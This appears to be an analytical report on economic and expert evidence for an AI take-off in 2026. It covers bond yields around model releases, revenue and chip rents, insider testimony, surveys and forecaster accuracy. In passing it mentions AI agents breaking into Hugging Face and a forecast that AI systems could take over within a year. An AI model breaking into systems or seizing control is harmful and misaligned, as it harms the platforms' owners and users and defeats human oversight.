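The distribution of the gains could matter more than either. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Shareholders become much richer, while people who live on wages and keep their savings in safe bonds have reason to fear for their incomes, so they save more. Maresca's earlier model (2025) had the opposite result. In that model, people expect wealth to determine who controls the AI economy,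 so they compete to accumulate it beforehand, and one-year rates rise to 10–16%. In reply to the general point about inequality, Chow and colleagues argue that the wealthy have the most influence on asset prices, so rates should rise if the wealthy expect to become much richer.

Yields could also fall because faster growth would make government debt less risky for lenders. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, calculate that an extra half a percentage point of productivity growth a year would hold American government debt near 124% of GDP in 2055, instead of the officially projected 172%. Even an extra tenth of a point would lower yields by about 0.7 points if investors fully allowed for it.

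### Bond yields around AI model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how American government bond yields respond to news about AI. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The 2025 version covered only releases in 2023 and 2024. For each date, Andrews and Farboodi added up the changes in yields from 15 or 30 trading days before the release to the same number of days after it, partly because outside testers often had early access.

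Yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if good news about AI raises rates. To see whether the fall could be chance, the researchers drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real set. After a correction for testing many kinds of bond, random dates produced changes as extreme as the real ones about 4% of the time with the 15-day window and 13% with the 30-day window.

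Some releases impress people and others disappoint them, so Andrews and Farboodi divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. The fall in yields was statistically significant only around the first group. With the 15-day window, random dates matched that group's result less than 1% of the time.

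The result is less secure than these percentages make it look. Sixteen of the releases were in 2025, and each had a window of 31 trading days, including 15 on either side of the release. The windows total 496 days, in a year with about 250 trading days. A typical day in 2025 therefore fell within two windows, and the researchers had to assume that every release in a group affected yields in the same way. A second statistical test, with different assumptions, gave weaker results. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that the effect of all releases together was hard to distinguish from zero.

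The size of the fall is also puzzling. In the simplest economic model, it would mean that the average release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and all 30 releases together lowered it by nearly 1.5 points. It is hard to believe that three years of progress in AI made investors that much more pessimistic about growth. The model could also explain the fall if each release made extreme outcomes, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, seem less likely, but that is no easier to believe. Andrews and Farboodi consider explanations based on inequality and government debt, but say they can't distinguish between them with their data. The price of insurance against an American government default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which is weak evidence against the debt explanation.

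*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the investment company PIMCO, takes the study as a sign that AI may lower rates in the medium term, even if it eventually raises growth. If so, an observer can learn very little from a moderate real rate, because yields could fall even as traders took AI more seriously. The study doesn't show what would happen if traders became convinced that 30% growth was a few years away. Each release probably changed their beliefs only slightly, and a large change could affect rates differently.

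### Why yields rose in 2026

The yield on ten-year American government bonds rose during 2026 from a little over 4% to 5.34% at the start of October, the highest since 2002. It fell to 4.85% in late November (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.85% as Buyers Chase Duration*), but rose back above 5% on 1 December after strong employment figures and a recovery in share prices (Once, 2026, *10-year Treasury yield pushes back above 5%*).

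The 10-year Treasury yield rose by 0.90 points in the year to 4 December, when it was 5.01%. *10-Year Treasury Yield History* (Vizer, 2026) divides that 5.01% into a real yield of 2.90% and 2.11% for expected inflation. The whole rise came from the real yield. Expected inflation fell, so it doesn't explain the rise, although an increase in it would have been the simplest explanation. Inflation may still have contributed indirectly, if traders thought the central bank would keep interest rates high to control it.

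Real yields are the part of interest rates that should rise before a take-off, and Stanford's Transformation Tracker counted them as mild evidence in July. The formula also gives a rise of 0.90 points if traders went from ruling out a take-off to seeing a 10% chance of 30% growth from 2029. But larger government deficits or heavy borrowing by companies could produce the same rise.

Strategists at the Dutch bank ING estimated that AI accounted for about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields, with inflation and deficits the main causes, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They attributed about 70% of AI's share to expectations of higher productivity and 25% to borrowing by AI companies. Expected productivity would then explain about 14% of the rise, or 0.13 of Vizer's 0.90 points. In the formula, 0.13 points corresponds to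 either 0.13 points more growth a year or a 1.5% chance of 30% growth from 2029. So even by ING's estimate, traders hardly expect a take-off. ING also noted that the ten-year real yield reached 4% during the internet boom around 2000, when investors had high hopes for a technology that did not transform growth.

Borrowing by technology companies has increased. Halperin mentioned a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion, which he understood to be the largest ever by a company with a high credit rating. This borrowing would raise rates even if the data centres it paid for turned out to be a waste of money.

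Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits for pushing up long-term yields. Companies as a whole are not overspending their income nearly as much as they did in the early 2000s, whereas the government's deficit is large by historical standards. Brooks uses the first week of November as a test, when AI shares fell sharply after the midterm elections because investors feared tighter rules on data centres. If AI had been pushing up long-term yields, those yields should have fallen too.

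Brooks looked mainly at the yield that bond prices imply for the ten years starting in 2036. If the ten-year yield is 5% and the 20-year yield is 5.5%, for example, investors must be expecting about 6% in the second decade. This yield did not fall, and Brooks concluded that the sell-off had essentially no effect on yields, although two-year and ten-year yields did fall that week. If traders thought new rules would delay a take-off by several years, they would expect some growth to come in the second decade instead of the first. The ten-year yield should then fall while the yield for the second decade held steady or rose, much as happened. One week of data isn't enough to distinguish this explanation from Brooks's, especially since a strong employment report pushed yields up at the end of that week.

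Deficits are still the more likely main cause of the rise in yields, because ING and Brooks both give them a leading role and it is unclear in theory whether hopes for AI raise yields. Yields have also risen in Europe and Japan, where investors worry about government finances too. But if the ten-year real yield rose from 2.9% to 7% without a debt crisis or a sharp tightening by the central bank, expectations of very fast growth would be one of the few remaining explanations.

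### What share prices can and cannot show

Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates as a sign of a take-off. In the simple theory, interest rates should rise whether traders expect AI to bring abundance or extinction. Shares would be worth more with abundance but nothing after extinction, so their prices could stay the same even if traders came to think both outcomes were more likely.

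Even without any risk of extinction, faster growth can lower share prices. It raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate that investors use to work out what those profits are worth today. If a company's dividends grow at a constant rate,

price ÷ dividend = 1 ÷ (real rate + risk premium − growth)

Faster growth can raise share prices, lower them or leave them unchanged, depending on *θ*. Suppose the risk premium, the additional return investors want for holding shares, is 3 percentage points, and the real rate follows the earlier formula with *ρ* at 1%. If *θ* is 1, a share costs 25 times its dividend whether growth is 2% or 4%, because the higher rate exactly cancels the faster growth. If *θ* is 2, an increase in growth from 2% to 4% lowers the price by a quarter, from about 17 times the dividend to 12.5 times. If *θ* is 0.5, the same increase raises the price by half, from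 about 33 times the dividend to 50 times.

Share prices also depend on who receives the profits. Suppose a take-off doubled all profits in the economy, but the share going to companies on the stock market fell from 80% to 30% because new private companies earned the rest. The profits of listed companies would fall by a quarter despite the boom. Conversely, if companies replaced workers with AI and profits rose from 12% to 15% of national income, profits would be 25% higher without any additional output. Chow and colleagues add that governments might take over a company that built transformative AI, or that the company might have promised to give most of its profits away.

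Share prices fell in February 2026 after an essay by Citrini became popular online, though the essay may not have caused the fall. It described a hypothetical economy in 2028 in which AI had replaced so many office workers that output grew while wages and consumer spending collapsed. Halperin doubted that this story made economic sense, since somebody has to receive the income from what companies produce. But the story shows how a belief that AI is very powerful could make investors sell shares.

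Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting change in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or in the share price of the chip-maker Nvidia around model releases. Nvidia sells to several of the leading AI companies, so its shares should be among the most sensitive to AI progress in general. Investors may have expected the releases, or the opposing effects may have cancelled out.

Corporate spending may be a better guide to what managers believe. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were about double. They calculate that the firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. The spending therefore shows that managers expect a great deal of revenue from AI, or fear losing their business to rivals if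 they don't spend, though either belief could be wrong.

### What buyers pay AI companies

Revenue depends less on predictions than interest rates and share prices do. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls it his favourite benchmark because customers who pay for AI are probably getting something useful from it. By his figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first months of 2026, it was growing at a rate that would make it eight times larger in a year. Its doubling time therefore fell from about seven months to five and then to four, so growth was accelerating.

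But Todd points out that the companies' total revenue can grow faster each year even if no single company's growth rate rises. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose one company earns $90 million and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns $10 million and grows tenfold. Together they grow 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster company makes up more of the total. This effect fades once Anthropic has most of the revenue. Anthropic's growth might also slow then, because it can no longer take so many customers from OpenAI. In the first quarter of 2026 its revenue grew at an annual rate of 81-fold, but Todd thought there were not enough chips for it to keep growing that fast.

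Revenue figures need care because AI companies count sales through partners in different ways. If a cloud company sells access to a model for $100 and keeps $30, the AI company can report either $100 or $70. Neither is wrong, but a switch between them can look like growth. In September 2026, news reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. Axios reported in October that this was $20 billion too high by OpenAI's usual method, because someone had adjusted the figure to count partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. A company that stayed at $50 billion by the narrower method would seem to have grown 40% if the next report used the broader one and put its revenue at $70 billion. At the end of November, OpenAI's figure was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to The Wall Street Journal.

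A two-month pause in one company's revenue growth is weak evidence against a take-off. OpenAI could have lost customers to Anthropic, in which case the industry as a whole might still be growing quickly. It could also have run short of chips. And a company whose AI had become very good at research might use its chips for research instead of renting them to customers, so revenue could stall just as an intelligence explosion began. Only the company's own records of how it divides its computing power would show which of these happened.

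### How much growth would be too much for an ordinary industry

Fast growth is normal for a successful young industry, but it must slow once the industry has reached most of its customers. Suppose AI companies together earn $100 billion a year, twice OpenAI's recent figure. If that tripled every year, it would reach $900 billion in two years and $8.1 trillion in four, or about a quarter of today's American GDP. Customers could pay that much only if AI was doing a large part of the work that people now do, or if the economy had grown enormously. An ordinary industry would slow down well before then, so revenue that was still tripling each year after passing $1 trillion would be strong evidence of a take-off in the economy. That evidence would take at least two more years to appear.

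Revenue per chip could provide earlier evidence. If AI companies' revenue grows faster than the supply of chips, each chip is doing more valuable work, as it should when the software running on it improves quickly. If revenue and the number of chips both triple, the companies are selling three times as much of roughly the same thing.

For a similar reason, Todd suggests watching the price of renting chips. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, cost about $2 an hour to rent in the spring of 2026, and Todd estimates that it can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI could fully replace an office worker who earns $50 an hour, companies would bid against each other for chips until the rent rose much closer to that wage. Rents had usually fallen by about 30% a year, as newer chips did the same work more cheaply, but they rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote.

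A shortage of memory or electricity could also raise rents, without any improvement in AI. It should be possible to tell the two causes apart after a year or two. High rents encourage manufacturers to build more chips, which would bring rents back down if a shortage was the only problem. If rents kept rising while the number of chips grew several-fold, buyers would have to be using each chip for much more valuable work.

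## What experts, company insiders and public debate reveal

Interest rates and share prices combine the beliefs of many traders without showing who holds them or why. People also state their beliefs about AI directly, in interviews, company filings, surveys and forecasts. A claim that AI is accelerating is evidence only if the speaker would be less likely to make it when AI is not accelerating. Its value as evidence therefore depends on what the speaker knows and what they gain by making it.

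### Who would have said it anyway

| Speaker | What they know | What they may gain | Would they say it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company insiders | Unreleased models, internal tests, daily use of the tools | Higher share prices, recruits, influence over regulation | Often, if they announce rapid progress every year |
| Outside experts | Public test scores, company reports, one another's work | Readers, funding, a reputation for foresight | Less often, if they have changed their minds in both directions before |
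| Press and public | Released products, and what insiders and experts tell them | An audience for the press, little for people answering surveys | Often, because any dramatic event attracts coverage |
| Officials | Company briefings, government statistics, sometimes confidential tests | Votes, budgets, a reason to act or to wait | Often, if voters are already worried |

Suppose a chief executive has a 95% chance of telling an interviewer that AI is speeding up research if a take-off is under way, and an 80% chance if it is not, because the claim attracts investors either way. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so hearing the claim would raise a 20% probability of a take-off to only 23%. An admission that research had slowed down would be far more informative, because it goes against the executive's interests. If the chance of that admission were 1% during a take-off and 10% otherwise, hearing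 it would lower the same 20% to about 2%.

### An interview, a securities filing and a resignation

An executive risks very little by making a claim in an interview, but a company risks more in an S-1, which it must file before selling shares to the American public, because investors can sue over false statements or important omissions in it. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

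Companies face legal risk mainly for leaving dangers out, so they list a great many. Investors can win damages if a company hid a danger that later materialised, but not merely because a listed danger never did. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's section on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic's section covers "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" as well as the Pentagon and the reputation of the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

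A sentence containing "may" in such a long list commits the company to little, but it suggests that Anthropic's lawyers thought the threshold was close enough that omitting it would be risky. A company can also mislead investors by saying something might happen when it knows it already has, so the wording is some evidence that Anthropic did not think it had crossed the threshold yet. The filing is not independent of METR's investigation, though. Anthropic had reviewed METR's report for confidential information, so it knew roughly what the report would say, and omitting the threshold from the filing would have looked bad within days.

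In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic played down the danger of its technology in its filing and tried to sound like a normal company. But the company presented "closing the loop", meaning AI that builds its own successors, as the core of its business plan, and warned that it would lose to its rivals without this. If that reading is right, Anthropic expects investors to like speed and dislike danger. The common objection that AI companies exaggerate for money would then apply more to their claims of acceleration than to their warnings of catastrophe.

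People who resign in protest give up a salary and often shares they have not yet earned. At Anthropic this could be a lot of money. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a public company worth $1 trillion, whose staff include both believers in its mission and people hoping to profit from the share sale. A resignation is therefore good evidence that someone is sincere, but much weaker evidence about the pace of research, because a person who thinks the company is reckless might leave whether its models were improving 1.3 times or three times as fast as before. Staff also give up less money by leaving once they can sell their shares, so resignations could rise after the sale without any change in AI.

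Former employees usually can't publish confidential figures to support a warning. Mowshowitz favours a subpoena from Congress, which would partly solve this problem because witnesses would have to answer specific questions and could be prosecuted for lying.

Another way to correct for bias is to compare the same speaker's statements over time. Anthropic's public statements moved closer to its threshold between April and November 2026. If the company always exaggerated by the same amount, that change would still be informative. The share sale makes this comparison less reliable, because it gave Anthropic new reasons to impress investors and legal reasons to mention risks.

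### What employees can see from inside

Insiders have better information than outsiders, but most of them see only their own part of the company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. People working there could easily believe that everything was speeding up, whether or not the next model was arriving sooner.

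Wilmers and colleagues also followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is better evidence than an impression because it compares each person's output with their own earlier output. It may still overstate the tools' effect if people tend to adopt them at the start of a busy project. The output included code, sales and processed contracts, and only some of that work helps improve AI.

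METR's interviews at Anthropic found no consensus among staff on how much of the company's speed-up came from AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports that one researcher said colleagues used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but AI now let them try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. That view deserves some weight because crediting AI would better suit the company's business plan, although the researcher may have known only one team well.

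The widely quoted twelvefold uplift came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. Colleagues can see such votes and may copy them, and people who feel little benefit may not vote. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. If McCandlish, with full access to the data, is unsure, a confident figure from a more junior employee should not carry much weight.

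### What staff and the public expect by 2030

Surveys can show whether insiders as a group differ from everyone else. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares how Anthropic's staff and a sample of American adults answered mostly the same questions in August. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but disagreed sharply about the future.

| | Anthropic staff | American adults |
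|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% of those with jobs |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present work by 2030 | More than half | 5% of those with jobs |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |
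| Growth of American GDP in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the survey, the 1,334 staff came from every department, and the researchers did not adjust the staff's answers to match the whole workforce. The polling company Morning Consult recruited the 10,980 adults from an online panel that people choose to join, then weighted them to resemble the population. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of adults answered "don't know", and the percentages leave them out. Staff did not have that option but could skip questions.

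These differences are too small to explain the gap over a Nobel-level discovery. If 15% of adults had answered "don't know" to that question, 33% of all those asked would have said yes. Even if all the unsure adults had leaned towards yes, the total would have been 48%. Staff who ignored the survey may have been less excited about AI than those who replied, but they would have to be numerous and very different to bring 91% down to the public's level.

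Sacher and colleagues think the groups differ mainly because they have had different experiences of AI. The groups do not seem to disagree about how the labour market works, since in both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply to an AI company, and the survey can't separate these explanations. Asking new recruits the same questions every year would help, because a difference caused by experience should grow with time at the company, while one caused by self-selection should be present on the first day.

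Employees and the public rated today's AI similarly. If employees were optimistic because they had used much better unreleased models, they should also have rated today's AI more highly than the public did. The similar ratings suggest that the two groups mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve from here. But employees may have been thinking only of released models, or many adults may have overrated systems they had hardly used.

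The researchers calculated the growth figures of 17.1% and 5.4% by putting each person's survey answers into an economic model that Anthropic had published in September. Respondents did not forecast these figures themselves. The public's figure of 5.4% is about twice the normal American rate, but many respondents may never have thought about economic growth. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contribute most to the gap between the two figures, and METR's 2025 trial with software developers found that people are poor judges of this.

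### Twenty-five researchers on automating their own work

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a path on which AI first becomes very good at programming, then works more and more independently, and finally makes scientific discoveries.

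The figure of 20 out of 25 is a misleading guide to what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% accepted. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. People who think about a risk for a living are more likely to consider it important and to talk about it. The share of all those invited who hold the same view as the 20 could be anywhere from 11%, if everyone who did not take part disagrees, to 97%, if they all agree.

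The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading AI companies. Company researchers may know something that academics do not, but they also have more to gain from believing that their work will transform the world. Former employees would be a useful comparison, since they keep much of the knowledge and may have less financial interest. But the sample included only four former employees, seven current employees and nine academics, five of whom were PhD students, which is too few people to test these explanations.

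The interviews took place in August and September 2025, just before the period in which METR found faster progress at Anthropic, so participants were not reacting to it. The interviews may be most useful for what they suggest about how much evidence outsiders will have in future. Seventeen participants expected companies to reserve more of their best research AI for internal use. Outside experts would then fall further behind, and everyone else would depend more on what insiders say. A start-up founder disagreed, arguing that companies could not afford to hold models back because they needed to raise perhaps another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. The need to attract investors would also give companies a reason to talk up their progress.

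### November 2026: one report and many revised forecasts

METR published its findings about Anthropic on 5 November. Within two weeks, several prominent commentators, including the AI Futures Project, had shortened their forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions. Paul Christiano now thought that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until work on alignment and security was in a much better state. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030. Cotra called the report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

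Mowshowitz changed his forecast only slightly and thought that many others were correcting an earlier mistake. In his first response to METR's report, he wrote that people inside the companies had already been "shouting from the rooftops" that their private information pointed to rapid progress. He asked what else anyone had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to contain.

His argument relies on the rule of probability that nobody should expect new evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction. Suppose someone gives a take-off a 30% chance and is 80% sure that METR will confirm a large speed-up. If confirmation would raise their estimate to 35%, a failure to confirm should lower it to 10%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 30%. Confirmation should raise their estimate to 70% only if they thought it was unlikely. For example,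 if they gave confirmation a 20% chance, a failure to confirm should lower their estimate to 20%.

The dispute is over whether it was reasonable to be surprised, as many well-informed people were. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and by Mowshowitz's account METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up factor of at least 1.5 in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5.

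Sceptics had good reason to ignore earlier warnings. In *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, Hamel and Zanini (2026) complain of about three years of "relentless" industry claims, for example that AI would eliminate half the workforce within a decade or that human-level AI would arrive by 2027. Such claims attract capital and talent whether or not they are true. If insiders announce a breakthrough with every new model, their next announcement is little evidence of one (its likelihood ratio is close to 1), and a sensible listener will ignore it.

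This reply is more convincing against general alarm than against numbers, because a company that says its speed-up has gone from "well short of" two to nearly two has made a claim that someone can check. It was still reasonable to wait for that check. METR had already shown that it was willing to contradict Anthropic. In its review of the company's February risk report, it wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Its agreement in November was therefore stronger evidence than another statement from Anthropic would have been. But METR worked from Anthropic's own records and interviews, so it could have missed errors in those records.

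The revised forecasts should count for much less than the report that prompted them. If METR's report had a likelihood ratio of 3, it would raise a 20% probability of a take-off to 43%. If three forecasters then moved their dates earlier because of the report, a reader who treated each revision as new evidence with a ratio of 3, instead of counting the report once, would end up at 87%. The forecasters also talk to one another. In her article, Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with the modelling, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project for comments. She works for METR, though she did not work on the investigation or see the unredacted report.

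Experts' reactions can still help readers who can't judge a technical report themselves. If ten specialists look for a mistake and find none, the report is more likely to be sound. But they can't check the evidence that Anthropic removed. The most dramatic reactions spread furthest, while people who read the report and changed nothing have little reason to announce it, so the reactions readers see are probably more dramatic than the average one. Mowshowitz himself worried that some people were overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

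### Whether public attention follows capability

Press coverage is even easier to overcount. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) is a copy of the Associated Press story about METR's report, which a television station in San Diego also carried. Lorica, Bot Mutiny and others published their own summaries within days. A count of articles would show a burst of news about acceleration, but these articles all draw on one investigation. Details also disappear as a story spreads. The Scripps version opens with the claim that Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year ago, whereas METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks and was very uncertain.

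A rise in public concern about AI is weak evidence about the speed of progress. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described a "twilight zone" in September, in which most people find AI only modestly useful while many of its builders fear that it could destroy humanity. Surveys by the Pew Research Center found a different contrast, which Pew's Eileen Yam described in an interview with Robert Wiblin as a "night and day" gap between a wary public and AI experts who were mostly very optimistic. The public's main fears were that AI would erode human abilities and that people could not control it, and someone can hold both fears while thinking that progress has stalled.

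In late 2025, Anthropic commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans, which it plans to repeat. With so many respondents, random error in a national figure is probably below one percentage point, so the survey can detect small shifts in public opinion. But a shift wouldn't necessarily mean that AI progress had sped up, since a film, an election or a rise in electricity prices could also change people's opinions.

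When Morning Consult repeated its August questions with 7,613 adults in late September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. Chance alone would rarely produce a change that large in samples of this size. People may have been responding to better AI or to recent headlines about Anthropic insiders warning that AI could end humanity this decade. The economic growth implied by their answers rose only from 5.4% to 5.6%, which suggests that few had changed their minds about how AI would affect ordinary work.

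Lawsuits mostly follow incidents, because somebody usually has to suffer harm before a court will hear the case. The number of incidents can rise simply because more people use AI. If agents cause one serious accident for every billion hours they work, and their working hours increase sixfold, there will be six times as many accidents even if the AI has not improved. Better safeguards could reduce incidents and hide a real rise in ability. Lawsuits also come months or years after the incidents, and their number depends on what the law allows.

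A single incident can be informative if AI does something that earlier AI could not have done. In July 2026, for example, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. What the agents managed to do is evidence about their ability, but the months of articles, complaints and speeches that follow such an event add almost no further evidence. Cotra considered METR's report a much bigger update about AI risk than the attack, even though its table of index scores was less dramatic.

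Political speeches often repeat what companies have said. Hamel and Zanini note that the industry's claims have shaped policy conversations in Washington and Brussels, so a minister who warns of self-improving AI may have no evidence beyond an executive's interview. The warning would be more informative if the government had tested unreleased models itself, or had spent a large sum or accepted an unpopular restriction because of what it learned.

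Officials can also collect testimony they can check. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* uses a Census Bureau survey from 2023 to 2026 to compare American businesses' predictions of their own AI use with what they later did. Adoption was at first slower than they predicted, then briefly faster, and has recently been close to their predictions. Managers know their own plans and gain little by boasting to a statistical agency, so their answers are a better guide than speeches to the spread of AI. If businesses' plans to use AI suddenly jumped and later surveys showed that they had followed through, it would be a sign that AI's effects were about to reach the wider economy, though not that AI research had sped up.

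## How past forecasts of AI progress have turned out

In November 2026, many commentators moved their AI forecasts to earlier dates. How much weight the new dates deserve depends partly on how well these people, and others like them, have predicted AI before. Since 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast benchmark scores and AI revenue would rise, but some forecasts about the wider economy predicted fast growth that never came.

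### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues note that the study of advanced AI has too few. Well-calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet.

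The Brier score rewards that ability too. If *p* is the probability someone gave to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not,

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* provides an example from a survey of 421 people. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity during 2025, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for autonomous AI. All three ratings went up, so the score is

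(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26

That score is slightly worse than saying 50% each time, even though two of the three forecasts were on the right side of 50%, because squaring the errors gives extra weight to the large one on weapons. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports scores of 0.081 for the best human forecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5 on a much larger set of questions, but scores on different question sets aren't comparable, because anyone can get a low score on a set full of near-certainties.

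For quantities such as benchmark scores, it matters whether the errors have a consistent direction. Suppose one forecaster's predictions are always 10 points too low, while another's are 10 points too low half the time and 10 points too high the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100. A reader can correct the consistent forecaster by adding 10 points to every prediction, but no such adjustment helps with the erratic one. In general,

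average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

People who say AI will progress faster than forecasters expect assume that forecasters' average error is large, that it will stay the same, and that forecasters have not yet adjusted for it.

### Why a few related questions can't rank forecasters

If models improve unexpectedly fast, they tend to beat expectations in mathematics, coding and reading all at once, and everyone who was optimistic looks skilled. When the errors on every pair of *n* questions have a correlation of *ρ*, the questions are only as informative as this many independent ones:

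*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

If the questions in a forecasting contest have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, ten of them give as much information as 1.8 independent questions, and a hundred give as much as just under 2. Adding more AI benchmarks to a contest therefore does little to show who is good at forecasting.

The 2025 survey had eleven questions about AI, ten of which had a clear outcome. Ajeya Cotra came third out of 421 entrants, which is some evidence of skill, though someone would have come third even if luck alone had decided the ranking. Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

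Small differences are hard to detect even with a wider range of questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the website Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, but if the two teams had been equally good, chance would have produced a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points, which was too large to be explained by chance.

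A fair comparison of AI and human forecasters also requires both to forecast at the same time. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled humans on its benchmark (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts all dated from 2024. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells the work of human forecasters.

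### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields and others were "superforecasters". As *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains, most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened:

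| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts seem to have done better than the superforecasters, but how much better depends on whether the four results are independent. If they are, multiplying the probabilities in each column makes the outcomes about 65 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. However, all four results reflect rapid progress in language models. If they count as a single result, the ratio is only between 2 and 4.

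Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. On climate technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. They had expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts had also expected more progress than the superforecasters in AI, but there it made their forecasts more accurate.

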